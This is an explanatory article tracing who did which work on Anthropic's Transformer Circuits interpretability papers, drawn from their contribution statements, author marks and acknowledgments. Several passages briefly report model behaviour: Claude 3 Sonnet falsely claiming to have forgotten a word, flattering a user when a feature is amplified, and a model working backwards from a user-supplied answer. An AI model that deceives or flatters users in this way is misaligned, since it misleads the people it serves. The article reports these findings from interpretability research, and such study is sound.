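# Who built Anthropic's Transformer Circuits papers, according to their contribution statements

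## What do the contribution statements record, and how did the author lists change?

The Transformer Circuits Thread is a series of papers and shorter notes by the interpretability team at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude language models. The team has published it on a dedicated website since December 2021. The series covers mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. These computations form during training and are not written by hand, and the people who train a large model often cannot tell how it arrives at an answer.

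Several of the thread's papers have two dozen authors or more. A reader can learn little from a list that long, because it includes both the person who had the central idea and the person who kept the computing cluster running, and the order of the names is at best a hint of who did what. Many of the papers therefore include a contribution statement, which records who did which part of the work. Five papers from 2021 to 2025 mark the main stages of the research, and all five have one.

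### The five papers and their vocabulary

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) studied very small versions of the transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. These models had at most two layers and contained only attention, the component that moves information from one position in a text to another. They made much less progress on a transformer's other main component, the layers of artificial neurons between its attention layers.

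Two years later, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) addressed those neurons in *Towards Monosemanticity*. They found one neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They looked for better units, called features, in the model's activations, the numbers a network computes internally while processing an input. A feature is a direction in the activations that stands for a recognisable concept. Dictionary learning is the general method of finding a set of features, and the team does it with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite activations as a few active features out of many. The model had a single layer with 512 neurons, and the largest autoencoder extracted 131,072 features from them.

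*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) applied the same method to Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic's customers were using at the time, and trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features.

Two papers appeared together in March 2025. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) presented a way to draw attribution graphs, which are diagrams showing which features influenced other features and the output on a single prompt. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. They found, among other things, that when the model writes a rhyming couplet, it often has candidate rhyme words active before it starts the second line.

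A good deal of the text in the statements is about two kinds of supporting work, infrastructure and interfaces. Infrastructure is the software and computing systems used to train models, collect activations and run experiments. Interfaces are interactive displays that researchers or readers use to explore a model's features or computations.

### Did the practice come from Distill?

The thread's name resembles that of an older project, the Circuits thread on vision models in Distill, an online machine learning journal. The Transformer Circuits Thread's home page still lists the Distill thread, dated March 2020 to April 2021, below Anthropic's own papers. Elhage and colleagues present their work as an attempt to do for language models what the Distill authors had done for one image classifier. Chris Olah and Shan Carter wrote "Zoom In", the 2020 article that introduced the circuits approach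 in Distill, with four others, and both later appear on the Anthropic papers.

The contribution statements plausibly came from Distill too, given the shared authors and the papers' debt to Distill for their comments sections, but the Anthropic papers do not establish this. Both Elhage and colleagues and Bricken and colleagues credit the original Circuits thread and Distill's experiment with discussion articles as the inspiration for a section of comments and replications by other researchers. Neither gives them similar credit for the contribution statement, and the statements of 2021, 2023 and 2024 do not name a model for their form.

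### How the authors built the statements

The 2021 statement has one prose paragraph for each type of work: the theoretical framework, the analysis of small models, writing, infrastructure for analysing models, visualizations, model training, the computing cluster and other contributions. The prose format lets Elhage and colleagues explain how the work developed and what they considered important. For example, they describe an internal website for inspecting models, which does not appear in the paper itself, as "very important to the evolution of our thinking".

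The statement names 20 of the 25 authors. Amanda Askell, Yuntao Bai, Anna Chen, Dawn Drain and Jackson Kernion have no individual credit. They can be covered only by the collective credits, which go to most of Anthropic's technical staff for contributing to the training systems and to all staff for giving feedback.

By 2023 the authors had switched to a list of tasks. Bricken and colleagues divide the work into 16 entries under five headings, and each of the 24 authors appears in at least one. Some of the tasks are small. Yifan Wu, for example, is credited with importing a public text dataset so that the team could train on standard material. Four people share an entry called "Support", which ranges from infrastructure to labelling features and commenting on the draft. The list also includes work on an approach the team dropped. Before settling on sparse autoencoders, the team had hoped to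 train models whose neurons would be interpretable from the start, and the statement credits Brian Chen with the experiments and counterexamples that persuaded the others this was less promising.

The 2024 statement is even more detailed and includes all 26 authors by name. Templeton and colleagues name the writers of each part of the text, a lead for each of six sections, and the makers of nearly every diagram. They distinguish the person who drafted a diagram from the people who then "heavily improved" it. They also sometimes credit the stages of a single idea separately. For example, Trenton Bricken proposed a change to the penalty that keeps features sparse and tried it in a related setting, and Tom Conerly and Adly Templeton then confirmed that it helped in this one.

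Ameisen and colleagues sorted their contributions under six headings: development of methodology, infrastructure and tooling, the interactive graph interface, case studies, paper production and review, and support and leadership. The interface, which was one of 16 entries in 2023, got its own heading in 2025.

### The marks beside the names

Symbols beside the names at the top of each paper give a quicker guide to roles, with a short key to explain them. The symbols' meanings changed over the years.

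The key to the 2021 author list marked core research and core infrastructure contributors separately, and Nelson Elhage, listed first, has both marks. The contribution statement describes a year of conversations and experiments among Elhage, Catherine Olsson, Neel Nanda and Olah, and then calls them "these core research contributors".

Bricken and colleagues dropped the division and used one label, core contributor, for five people who did very different work. Most of Templeton's credits are for engineering and for improving the autoencoders, while Adam Jermyn's are for analysis, diagrams and writing. From 2023 on, the asterisk marks a person as central to the paper, and only the contribution statement describes what they did.

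The 2025 *Biology* paper added the rank of lead contributor, above core contributor. The new mark is presumably Jack Lindsey's, since he is listed first and lacks the core contributor's asterisk that he has in the companion paper. Both 2025 papers also define a diamond as "Work performed while at Anthropic", which implies that it is for people who had left by the time of publication.

| Paper | Date | Authors | Also on the previous paper in this table | Core contributors | Corresponding author |
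|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elhage and colleagues | December 2021 | 25 | – | Elhage, Nanda, Olsson, Olah (research) | Olah |
| Bricken and colleagues | October 2023 | 24 | 5 | Bricken, Templeton, Batson, B. Chen, Jermyn | Olah |
| Templeton and colleagues | May 2024 | 26 | 12 | Templeton, Conerly | Henighan |
| Ameisen and colleagues | March 2025 | 27 | 18 | Ameisen, Lindsey, Pearce, Gurnee, Turner, B. Chen, Citro, Batson | Batson |
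| Lindsey and colleagues | March 2025 | 27 | 27 (same people, different order) | Gurnee, Ameisen, B. Chen, Pearce, Turner, Citro, Batson; Lindsey as lead | Batson |

### Who came and who went

The author lists stayed nearly the same length over four years, but almost all the names changed. Only Olah, Tom Henighan and Conerly are on every list in the table.

Most of the turnover happened between 2021 and 2023, when 20 of 25 names disappeared. This is probably partly because the criteria for authorship changed. The 2021 list includes people credited for the company's general training systems or for running its research cluster, and five more (Dario Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish) who were thanked together for high-level feedback. None of those five is on the 2023 list. By 2024, training the model under study or running the cluster was no longer enough to make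 someone an author. Templeton and colleagues thank the people who did that work by team in the acknowledgments.

The author lists were partway through this change in 2022. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* followed up the 2021 paper's finding that certain attention heads continue patterns from earlier in a text. *Softmax Linear Units*, which tested a network design meant to make neurons easier to interpret, has 33 authors, including all 25 from the 2021 paper. *Toy Models of Superposition*, a study of how small networks can represent more features than they have neurons, has 16 authors, nine of whom were on the 2021 paper. The others include Tristan Hume, Nicholas Schiefer, Shauna Kravec and Robert Lasenby, who all went on to work on *Towards Monosemanticity*. The number of 2021 authors on the team's papers had therefore begun to fall before dictionary learning became its main method.

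After 2023 the author lists became steadier. Half of the 2023 authors were on the 2024 paper, and 18 of that paper's 26 authors were on the two 2025 papers. The team said in an update on the Transformer Circuits Thread (2024) that it had kept hiring and expected to grow substantially into the next year. Nine names on the 2025 papers are new to the table, including Wes Gurnee, who was a core contributor from the start. Eight of the 2024 authors are missing from the 2025 papers. Six of them had helped find the safety-relevant features in Claude 3 Sonnet, such as features for deception or dangerous content, so they may have joined only for that part of the paper and then returned to other work.

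Core contributor status changed more than authorship did. All five core contributors of 2023 are still authors in 2025, but only Joshua Batson and Brian Chen are marked as core again. Templeton and Conerly, the two core contributors of 2024, are listed in 2025 as authors without core status.

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, a later paper that extends the 2025 method to attention, has a much shorter author list. It has 11 names, with Harish Kamath first, according to the reference list of *CLT-Forge* (2026), a paper about a software library for building attribution graphs. Eight of the 11, including Olah and Conerly, had worked on the 2025 pair. Henighan is not listed. The list may be shorter because the paper covers a narrower question, and one paper is not enough to show that the team had changed its habits.

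### How far the statements can be trusted

The authors write the contribution statements themselves, no outsider checks them, and the authors have acknowledged that they are rough. In 2021 Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "impossible to disentangle" the contributions to their theoretical framework. They gave one example each for Elhage, Olsson and Nanda and three for Olah, and added that these were a small slice of what each had done. That paragraph is good evidence that the four built the framework together, but it can't reliably be used to rank them. The 2023 statement includes a similar remark, that it is hard for "the other authors" to convey how much work Bricken and Templeton put into the autoencoders. Such remarks are unusual, and the entries otherwise give no measure of effort, so a week's work can look the same as a year's.

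The contribution statements are also incomplete. After publication, Elhage and colleagues reported that a bug had distorted one of their diagrams. The bug was in a library they had written to handle large matrices efficiently. The infrastructure paragraph of their contribution statement credits two other pieces of software in detail but does not mention this library, and the correction refers to the library's programmer only as "the implementer".

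The contribution statements omit much of the labour that the research depended on. For the 2024 paper, the pretraining and finetuning teams trained the model, the systems team supported the cluster, and security, recruiting, facilities and communications staff helped in other ways. Templeton and colleagues thank these groups in the acknowledgments, mostly without naming individuals, and Ameisen and colleagues do so in nearly the same words. A count of infrastructure work based only on the statements would therefore include the interpretability team's own tools but omit most of the underlying systems.

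Some people also helped with one paper and were authors of another. In 2023, Emmanuel Ameisen was among the colleagues thanked for exploring features at an internal "Feature Party", and Hoagy Cunningham was thanked for comments on the work. Both were authors in 2024. Kamath and Rodrigo Luger reviewed a draft of *Circuit Tracing* before they became authors of the attention paper. Martin Wattenberg was thanked in 2021, co-wrote *Toy Models* in 2022, and was thanked again in 2023 and 2025.

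For the same reason, a missing name does not show that someone left. Andy Jones is listed on the 2021 and 2024 papers but not the 2023 one. Carson Denison, Schiefer, Lasenby and Nicholas Joseph are listed in 2023 but not in 2024, yet the 2024 acknowledgments thank two of them for help with a dataset of unsafe code and the other two for reviewing the draft. The evidence that Nanda left is explicit. He was a core research contributor in 2021, but he appears in the comments section of *Towards Monosemanticity* as "an external mechanistic interpretability researcher" who had replicated its main results.

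Each paper ends with a suggested citation, and in two papers the names in it do not match those at the top. The 2023 citation for Bricken and colleagues includes Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who is in neither the author list nor the contribution statement. The acknowledgments list him among the colleagues thanked for giving feedback or exploring features. The 2024 citation leaves out Alex Tamkin, Esin Durmus, Hume and Francesco Mosconi, all of whom the contribution statement credits with finding safety-relevant features. Later papers copy these citations, so a count from bibliographies gives 25 authors for 2023 and 22 for 2024. The names at the top of each paper are a better basis for counting because they match the contribution statement in both years.

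The labels can also change after publication. On the original web page of the 2024 paper, the asterisks beside Templeton and Conerly mean "Core Contributor". In the PDF that Templeton and colleagues posted to a preprint server in May 2026, the same asterisks mean "Equal contribution". The first label distinguishes the two from the other 24 authors, while the second compares them with each other, so neither implies the other. The contribution statement credits both with long lists of overlapping engineering work, but readers can't tell from it whether their shares were equal.

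## Who led the research, managed the team and wrote the papers?

In 2021 Chris Olah led the project, supplied the paper's founding ideas and wrote its first draft. From 2023 on, different people ran the project, managed the team and advised on research direction. The contribution statements list all three jobs under "leadership", with the names of the people who did each. Olah's recorded role is smaller in each successive statement.

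### Olah's project in 2021

Elhage and colleagues end the 2021 statement with "Chris Olah led the project", and earlier in it they credit him with the foundational ideas of their framework, a way of rewriting a transformer's calculations so that people can study its parts separately. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, which later layers read. Because the total is a plain sum, researchers can expand the equations of a small attention-only model into separate terms, one for each path from the input to the output.

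Olah also discovered induction heads. An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts that whatever followed it will come next. These heads develop only in models with at least two attention layers, because they depend on information that a head in an earlier layer has moved into place.

The other three core research contributors were Nelson Elhage, Catherine Olsson and Neel Nanda. Elhage found evidence that some neurons clear old information out of the residual stream, which suggested that the stream works as a communication channel with limited capacity. Olsson characterized dozens of neurons and attention heads. Nanda improved the group's understanding of how attention heads compose, that is, how one head uses the output of another, as induction heads do.

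Olah and Nanda did the paper's analysis of small models. Elhage and colleagues write that this analysis was "heavily based on previous experiments", many of them by Elhage and Olsson, and that Elhage made the attention-only models. Judging contributions only by who produced the published results would therefore underrate Elhage and Olsson.

The writing was more centralized. Olah drafted the article, Nanda made major improvements to how the material is taught, and Elhage edited it for clarity. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, contributed heavily to the high-level framing. Amodei, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Andy Jones are also credited with especially important insights into the framework, and the first three are thanked separately for high-level feedback. Nobody is credited with managing the team.

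### Project lead, team manager and research adviser

By 2023, the contribution statements had a separate entry for leadership. According to Bricken and colleagues, Tristan Hume led an early version of the dictionary learning project, then handed it over to Tom Henighan, who led the project that produced the paper. Shan Carter managed the overall team, and Olah provided "general research guidance". A year later, Templeton and colleagues again named Henighan as leader of the dictionary learning project and Carter as manager of the interpretability team, and they credited Olah with "high-level research guidance".

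Bricken and colleagues do not say when or why Henighan took over from Hume. Hume still helped build and maintain the basic framework for the 2023 experiments and took part in the early tests of dictionary learning on toy problems. In 2024 he was one of eight people who found the safety-relevant features, but he had no leadership credit.

Henighan, Carter and Olah held these jobs in both years but weren't marked as core contributors in either. The mark was evidently given for hands-on work on the paper, so it doesn't reliably show who was in charge.

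The leadership entries also don't reliably show who chose the method. Bricken and colleagues credit Trenton Bricken with first implementing sparse autoencoders and advocating for them, and Brian Chen's experiments turned the team away from training models to be interpretable from the start. Neither has a leadership credit, but their work did a lot to determine what the team would spend the next year on. Olah and Henighan may well have made the final decision, but the statement does not cover that.

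The phrases "general research guidance" and "high-level research guidance" are too vague to compare, but Olah's other credits give a better idea of how his work changed. He appears in six of the eight paragraphs of the 2021 statement, eight of the 16 entries in 2023 and five of the 13 in 2024. These counts are rough because the entries vary a lot in size. In 2021 Olah helped with the software for analysing models, but by 2024 he had no credit under infrastructure, tooling or algorithms.

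### Analysis and drafting in 2023

Olah was still doing a good deal of research himself in 2023. He alone analysed what the paper calls "finite state automata", groups of features that trigger one another through the text the model writes. In a variable name such as ARRAY_MAX_VALUE, one feature is active on the capitalised words and makes an underscore more likely, and another is active on the underscore and makes another capitalised word more likely. Olah also developed plots that compare how strongly a feature activates on text that fits its supposed meaning and on text that does not.

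Joshua Batson has nearly as many entries as Olah. He analysed universality, or whether features found in one model also appear in another, with engineering support from Bricken and Henighan. He compared two models that differed only in the random numbers used in training. For each feature in the first model, he looked for the feature in the second whose activity matched it most closely. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for individual neurons, which suggests that the features are more than an accident of one training run.

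Adam Jermyn tested whether the features were interpretable. He and Nick Turner wrote a 14-point scoring rubric. A scorer proposes a meaning for a feature, then rates how well it fits the text where the feature is active and the words the feature makes more likely. Jermyn scored a random set of features by hand, so the team could check interpretability without relying on examples it had picked for being impressive.

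Batson, Jermyn and Olah together analysed feature splitting, in which one feature from a small autoencoder splits into several narrower ones in a larger autoencoder. The authors found hundreds of features for the word "the", including one for physics texts and another for mathematics.

The same three people drafted most of the paper, and all the other authors gave feedback and edited. Adly Templeton and Bricken drafted the detailed appendix on dictionary learning. Batson and Olah managed the revisions after comments from inside and outside the company. Henighan, the project lead, has no separate drafting credit. He made one set of visualizations, helped examine individual features and contributed to the basic software.

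### Section leads and writers in 2024

The 2024 paper was longer and covered more kinds of work, and Templeton and colleagues divided both the coordination and the writing by section.

| Part of the paper | Lead | Writers |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction, discussion and related work | None listed | Olah |
| Scaling dictionary learning | Conerly | Lindsey, Conerly |
| Assessing feature interpretability | Jermyn | Jermyn, Turner, Bricken, Lindsey |
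| Feature survey | Jermyn | Jermyn, Cunningham; Lindsey helped edit |
| Features as computational intermediates | Batson | B. Chen, Ameisen, Batson |
| Searching for specific features | Batson | Lindsey, Batson |
| Safety-relevant features | Henighan | Lindsey, Olah |
| Appendix | None listed | Lindsey, Olah, Jermyn |

Ten people have writing credits on Scaling Monosemanticity, compared with five named drafters in 2023 and one in 2021. Olah wrote the introduction, the discussion and the comparison with other research. He also co-wrote the section on safety-relevant features, which explains why finding a feature for deception does not show that a model is deceiving anyone.

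Templeton and colleagues say the section leads "coordinated" their sections, but the job seems to have varied. Jermyn led two sections and was closely involved in the content of both. For the survey of features, he identified a family of features for famous individuals and worked with Jack Lindsey on families for code and lists. For the section on interpretability, he and Olah guided Turner's test of specificity, which measured whether a concept is present in the text when its feature is active. In that test, Claude 3 Opus, a more capable model than the one being studied, rated passages from 0 to 3.

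Batson, too, both coordinated work and did research. For the section on computational intermediates, which covers how features contribute to the model's answers, he and Emmanuel Ameisen designed and analysed an example in which the model had to make several inferences in a row. Brian Chen then validated and extended it.

Henighan probably organized other people's work on his section, including that of several people from outside the usual group of authors. He is not among the eight people credited with finding the safety-relevant features, and he did not write any part of the paper.

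Although Lindsey led no section and was not marked as a core contributor, he wrote for five of the eight parts and helped edit a sixth, more than anyone else. He also led the steering experiments, in which the researchers made a feature more or less active and watched how the model's behaviour changed. In one, making a feature for flattery more active led Claude to praise a user as an "unmatched genius" for claiming to have invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses". Templeton, whose name comes first on the paper and whose credits are again mostly for engineering, has no writing credit.

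The team's shorter notes from early 2024, several of which Templeton and colleagues cite, suggest a similar division of work. In March, Batson, Brian Chen and Jones wrote a note on using features to find circuits, and all three also worked on the computational section of the May paper or the tools behind it. In April, Lindsey alone wrote a note on how strongly features influence a model's behaviour, the question behind the steering experiments. Olah was still co-writing even short notes like these, and in January he, Templeton, Batson and Jermyn published one on predicting a model's future activations.

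### The 2025 papers

The author marks on the 2025 papers are much weaker evidence of leadership than the contribution statements of 2023 and 2024. Ameisen and colleagues mark Batson as a core contributor and the corresponding author. He was therefore central to the paper and is the person to contact about it, but he did not necessarily lead the project.

In earlier papers, the corresponding author was usually also the project lead. Olah had both roles in 2021 and Henighan had both in 2024, but in 2023 Henighan led the project while Olah was the corresponding author. Batson, the corresponding author in 2025, led the work if the usual pattern held, but if the roles were split as in 2023, he may have been its senior research adviser while someone else ran the project day to day.

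*Circuit Tracing* lists Olah, Carter and Henighan as authors without core status. They also lacked core status in 2023 and 2024, when they held the three main leadership jobs, so this doesn't show that they had stepped back.

The marks do show that some of the same people continued the research. Brian Chen, Ameisen and Batson, who wrote the 2024 section on features as computational intermediates, are all core contributors to *Circuit Tracing*. Their 2024 section examined how features affect one another and the model's output, and attribution graphs extended this to whole chains of features. Lindsey, the most frequent writer in 2024, is a core contributor to *Circuit Tracing* and apparently the lead contributor to its companion paper on Claude 3.5 Haiku. At least four core contributors to the 2025 work had therefore written substantial parts of the previous paper, three of them without being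 section leads.

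## Who built the visualizations and interactive interfaces?

The people who ran the experiments often also built the displays they needed. Olah made many of the visualizations in 2021, Brian Chen built the main interface in 2023, and Chen and Adam Pearce built the feature browser in 2024. While managing the team in 2023 and 2024, Carter also worked on the displays, usually with someone else.

### Why displays count as research

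Elhage and colleagues argue in the 2021 paper that without visualizations, researchers have to rely on summary statistics, which are a very limited way to understand something as complicated as a neural network. A good interface lets researchers look quickly through attention patterns, activations and weights. Elhage and colleagues think this helps with rigour as well as exploration, as long as people use the interface to ask the right questions.

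Dictionary learning made it even more important to inspect results by eye. With most machine learning systems, you can tell whether training has worked from one easily measured number. Bricken and colleagues spent a long time looking for such a number for their autoencoders but found nothing satisfactory, so people still had to read examples and judge whether a feature made sense.

The choice of display can also change what researchers conclude. When Ameisen and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, they made numerous mistakes when they labelled features from ordinary text alone. For example, they thought one feature represented sums ending in 5, but it actually responds to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which is just one way to get such a sum. The team also plotted each feature's activity over all two-digit addition problems. In these plots, a feature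 that depends on the sum produces diagonal lines, while one that depends on the numbers' last digits produces a grid.

Ameisen and colleagues list the interface as one of the eight main decisions behind their method. They also say their work differs from the two most similar studies by other researchers partly in having a more powerful set of visualizations.

### PySvelte and the internal website

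In the 2021 statement, Elhage and colleagues say Olah created PySvelte and many of the paper's visualizations, with contributions from Elhage and Olsson. PySvelte, which the team released publicly, is a software library that makes it convenient to use interactive visualizations from Python, the language most machine learning researchers work in. Olah also drew the paper's conceptual illustrations, and Ben Mann set up a system for sharing visualizations securely.

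Elhage and Olsson built the internal website on top of Garcon, the team's software for reading data out of models. Researchers could use the site to look at example texts from a dataset, or edit a text and see the model's activations and attention patterns. The contribution statement credits them for the site in its paragraph on infrastructure, so someone who read only the paragraph on visualizations would think they had just helped Olah. The website may have mattered more to the research than some of the published figures, given how much the authors say it influenced their thinking.

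A correction to the 2021 paper fixed a bug in a diagram of how strongly the attention heads in a two-layer model use one another's output. The original diagram highlighted the link between induction heads and a head that attends to the previous word. The corrected one showed that two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several words, so the heads used one another's output more than the paper had suggested.

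### How the 2023 statement divides the credit for one interface

In their 2023 contribution statement, Bricken and colleagues credit Brian Chen with creating the feature interface "with support from Shan Carter". It replaced "a much earlier version" by Trenton Bricken. The entry doesn't specify whether Chen reused any of that version, or whether Carter's support was design advice, code or something else.

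Bricken and Adly Templeton wrote the tools that collected the interface's data. Templeton's software measured the effect of removing a feature from the model's activations.

For each feature, the interface shows passages of text where the feature is active and the words the feature makes more likely. An orange background marks the words on which the feature is active. A coloured underline shows how removing the feature changes the model's prediction of each word, with blue meaning the prediction gets worse. Readers can browse features from 90 separately trained autoencoders, or start from one of 25 texts and see every feature active on each word.

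Carter made the maps of features using UMAP, an algorithm that arranges complex data on a flat surface so that similar items tend to end up close together. One interactive map combines 4,096 features from the autoencoder the paper studies most closely with 512 from a smaller one. Bricken and colleagues list Carter's maps under feature splitting, and a combined map suits that subject because it can show a feature close to the ones it split into.

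People doing the analysis made several of the paper's other displays. Olah plotted feature activity, and Batson developed scatter plots of logits, the scores a model gives to each possible next word. Henighan made displays of text the model wrote while the researchers held a feature at a fixed value. Olah, Batson, Jermyn and Carter drew the diagrams, partly from data that others had generated.

### Browsing and steering millions of features

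By 2024 there were far too many features for anyone to look through, so Templeton and colleagues needed several tools for finding and testing them. Different people built these tools.

Chen and Pearce made the interactive feature browser and the examples in the paper's text. The paper illustrates a feature with excerpts from the 20 texts that activate it most strongly, and readers can click the feature's number to see a larger, randomly sampled set. The random sample is a useful check because the strongest examples can make a feature look more precise than it is. Templeton, Jonathan Marcus and Tom Conerly made the displays work for millions of features.

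Pearce made the interactive map of features, with support from Hoagy Cunningham. He also built a display of feature neighbourhoods, which are groups of features whose directions in the model's activations lie close together. Cunningham, Jermyn and Callum McDougall had done preliminary work on neighbourhoods, and Jermyn chose which regions to point out in the published examples. Pearce and Cunningham also developed a way to search for related features by looking at a known feature's nearest neighbours.

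Jack Lindsey created the steering interface with help from Marcus, and Conerly made it faster. Steering first splits the model's activations into the part that the autoencoder can reconstruct from its features and the remainder. The researcher sets one feature to a chosen value, and the software replaces the reconstructed part with a version that includes the change.

Lindsey built the tool for experiments that he led himself. In one, the researchers asked Claude 3 Sonnet to forget a word, which it cannot do. The model normally claimed to have forgotten it, but when they set a feature for internal conflict to twice its maximum value, it revealed the word and said that it could not forget.

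The team also built interfaces for more specific tasks. Marcus, Chen, Lindsey and Cunningham built displays showing which features were active on one or more prompts. Bricken built a tool for finding images that strongly activate a given feature, and Lindsey built one for finding the features active on a given image. Chen and Pearce built visualizations of attributions, which estimate how much each feature contributed to an output.

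### Did Carter and Pearce make the visualizations?

Scaling Monosemanticity (2024) credits Carter with work on nine sets of diagrams, more than anyone else, and lists at least one other person for each. This partly supports naming Carter and Pearce, the obvious choices, in a one-line summary of who did the visualizations.

| Diagrams in the 2024 paper | Carter's role | Other people's roles |
|---|---|---|
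| Feature specificity | Support | Turner and Olah made them |
| Histogram of specificity scores | Support | Turner made it |
| Feature completeness | Support | Cunningham made them |
| Steering examples | Joint maker | Lindsey and Turner, joint makers |
| Features representing functions in code | Joint maker | Lindsey, joint maker |
| Features ranked by activation and attribution | Joint maker | Ameisen, joint maker |
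| Code errors | Improved the draft | Jermyn drafted them from Citro's results; Lindsey also improved them |
| Code syntax and lists | Improved the visual style | Jermyn drafted them; Lindsey improved the choice of features; Citro made them interactive and worked on the style |
| Annotated feature neighbourhoods | Improved the drafts | Jermyn drafted them; Pearce also improved them |

Carter seems to have been the person colleagues went to when a diagram needed to be clearer. In several cases someone else had already decided what to show and made a first version. Jermyn, for instance, drafted three of the nine sets, but a reader who saw only the finished diagrams would probably not count him among the people who made the visualizations.

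Pearce worked on fewer of the diagrams but more of the interactive displays. He and Craig Citro developed the pipeline that turned the text and interactive visualizations into the published paper. Carter, Pearce and Olah guided the paper's overall visual style.

For the 2024 paper, Chen made the feature browser with Pearce, and Lindsey made the steering interface, so naming only Carter and Pearce would be incomplete. Twelve people are credited in the contribution statement's section on diagrams alone. Naming only those two would be even less accurate for the earlier papers, because Pearce isn't an author of either and Carter isn't an author of the 2021 paper. Chen built the main interface for the 2023 paper. Olah is credited with work on visualizations or interfaces in all three years.

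### Working with attribution graphs in 2025

The 2025 papers needed a different interface because the researchers wanted to follow connections between features. Even for a short prompt, an attribution graph can have millions of connections. Ameisen and colleagues use an algorithm to remove the less important ones, but the graph often still has hundreds of features and other elements, with tens of thousands of connections, which is too much for a researcher to take in at once.

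The attribution-graph interface lets users start at the model's output and trace the most important paths back towards the prompt. They can hover over or click on an element for more information, and return to paths they have already explored. They can also select part of the graph and combine related features into groups called supernodes. For example, in one prompt, the model has to complete the acronym of the "National Digital Analytics Group". Three features respond to the word "Digital" in different forms and contexts, but only its first letter matters for this prompt, so the researchers grouped them.

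Lindsey and colleagues describe the process for a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They first looked at examples for individual features, then grouped the features for Dallas, Texas, capitals and the answer, Austin. The graph then showed one path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, which suggested that the model works out the state before naming its capital. To test this, they replaced the Texas features with California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento".

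The published diagrams are much simpler than the graphs the researchers worked with. In one figure, Lindsey and colleagues compare three maths prompts for which the model writes the digit 8 at a crucial step. In the first graph it calculates a square root, in another it appears to be guessing, and in the third it works backwards from an answer the user had supplied. Drawing these simpler graphs required deciding which features to group and which to leave out, and the researchers call their simplifications subjective. They provide the full interactive graph beside each case study and warn that the interface takes some time to learn.

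Ameisen and colleagues shared the code for the interface's front end, the part that runs in the user's browser. Its displays of individual features are similar to those in the 2024 paper, so the 2025 interface builds partly on Chen and Pearce's earlier work. Both researchers are marked as core contributors to the 2025 papers, but that mark covers central work of any kind, so we can't tell from it who built the new interface.

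Grouping the features by hand was slow. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate it with clustering methods, but none could produce all the groupings they needed. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, had more success by giving a language model descriptions of the features and asking it to group them. For 97 of 100 prompts like the Dallas one, their system found a group for the intermediate step, such as Texas. By automated measures, its groups were as interpretable as those made by people. Patel and colleagues then used the system to annotate 1,000 graphs and had a language model pick out those that seemed worth studying.

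## Who built the software and computing infrastructure?

Nelson Elhage wrote the main research software for the 2021 paper, and most of Anthropic's technical staff had helped build the training systems it depended on. By 2024 the interpretability team had its own large training system, for which Adly Templeton, Tom Conerly and Jonathan Marcus have most of the credits.

### Garcon and the company's shared systems

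Elhage and colleagues call a library named Garcon the "crucial piece of software infrastructure" behind their analysis. Elhage created it with help from Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish and Olah. Garcon gives researchers easy access to the activations and parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) of models of any size. A large model is spread across many chips, so without a tool like this, even looking at one attention pattern can take a lot of programming.

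"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" presents examples from models with at most two layers, which hardly need such a tool. But the paper explains that experiments on large models also shaped the framework, and those experiments required Anthropic's training systems and computing cluster.

Brown, McCandlish and Jared Kaplan led the work on distributed training, in which many machines train one model. Nicholas Joseph, Tom Henighan and Ben Mann were core contributors, and Elhage, Kamal Ndousse, Andy Jones, Zac Hatfield-Dodds and Danny Hernandez also contributed. Henighan and Nova DasSarma managed the research cluster and kept it stable, with advice from Brown and McCandlish. DasSarma also helped when the interpretability researchers needed to run "unorthodox jobs" on the cluster.

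The 2021 author list includes so many general engineers because twelve of the 25 authors are credited with model training, the cluster or both. Henighan, Ndousse and DasSarma have no other individual credit. Henighan later led the dictionary learning project, but first appears in the series purely as an engineer.

The team also wrote software for the mathematics. The framework involves matrices with as many as 50,000 rows and columns, but each is the product of much narrower matrices, some only 64 columns wide. Multiplying two matrices in the opposite order doesn't change the nonzero eigenvalues (eigenvalues are numbers that describe how a matrix stretches its inputs), so software can compute them from a 64-by-64 matrix. According to Elhage and colleagues, choosing the right algorithm often makes a calculation that was painfully slow on a graphics chip instant on an ordinary processor. The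 bug behind the paper's faulty diagram came from applying a similar reordering to the Frobenius norm, a measure of a matrix's overall size that depends on the order of multiplication.

### Billions of activations from a tiny model

The 2023 paper studied a very small model but needed a lot of data. Templeton, Trenton Bricken, Henighan and Tristan Hume built and maintained the basic framework for dictionary learning. Templeton, working with Bricken and Conerly, then did the engineering to run experiments on large numbers of tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads.

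To make the training set, the team ran the model on 40 million passages of public text and saved its activations at 250 tokens in each, which gave 10 billion sets of activations. They mixed these so that each training batch came from many texts. They trained the autoencoders on just over 8 billion of them, using each one only once.

Bricken and colleagues found that more data made the features seem "sharper" and easier to interpret, so the engineering affected the quality of the results as well as the speed of the work. Bricken and Templeton established how much dataset size mattered and introduced neuron resampling. During training, some of an autoencoder's units stop responding to anything. Resampling periodically finds these units and resets them to match activations that the autoencoder is representing badly.

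Conerly's other credits in 2023 are for helping broadly with infrastructure, keeping code quality high and greatly speeding up the tools that collected data for the visualizations. Robert Lasenby made tools for training extremely small language models and for testing the sparse designs the team later dropped. Templeton wrote software to plot comparisons between experiments automatically, and made copies of the model with shuffled weights as a baseline. If an autoencoder found equally good features in these copies, the features it found in the real model would reveal little about what that model had learned.

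Bricken, Cem Anil, Carson Denison and Amanda Askell built a pipeline that used a language model to assess how interpretable the features were. According to the contribution statement, the pipeline was only possible because of infrastructure work by Tim Maxwell, Nicholas Schiefer and Joseph. The statement doesn't credit any of those three with analysis.

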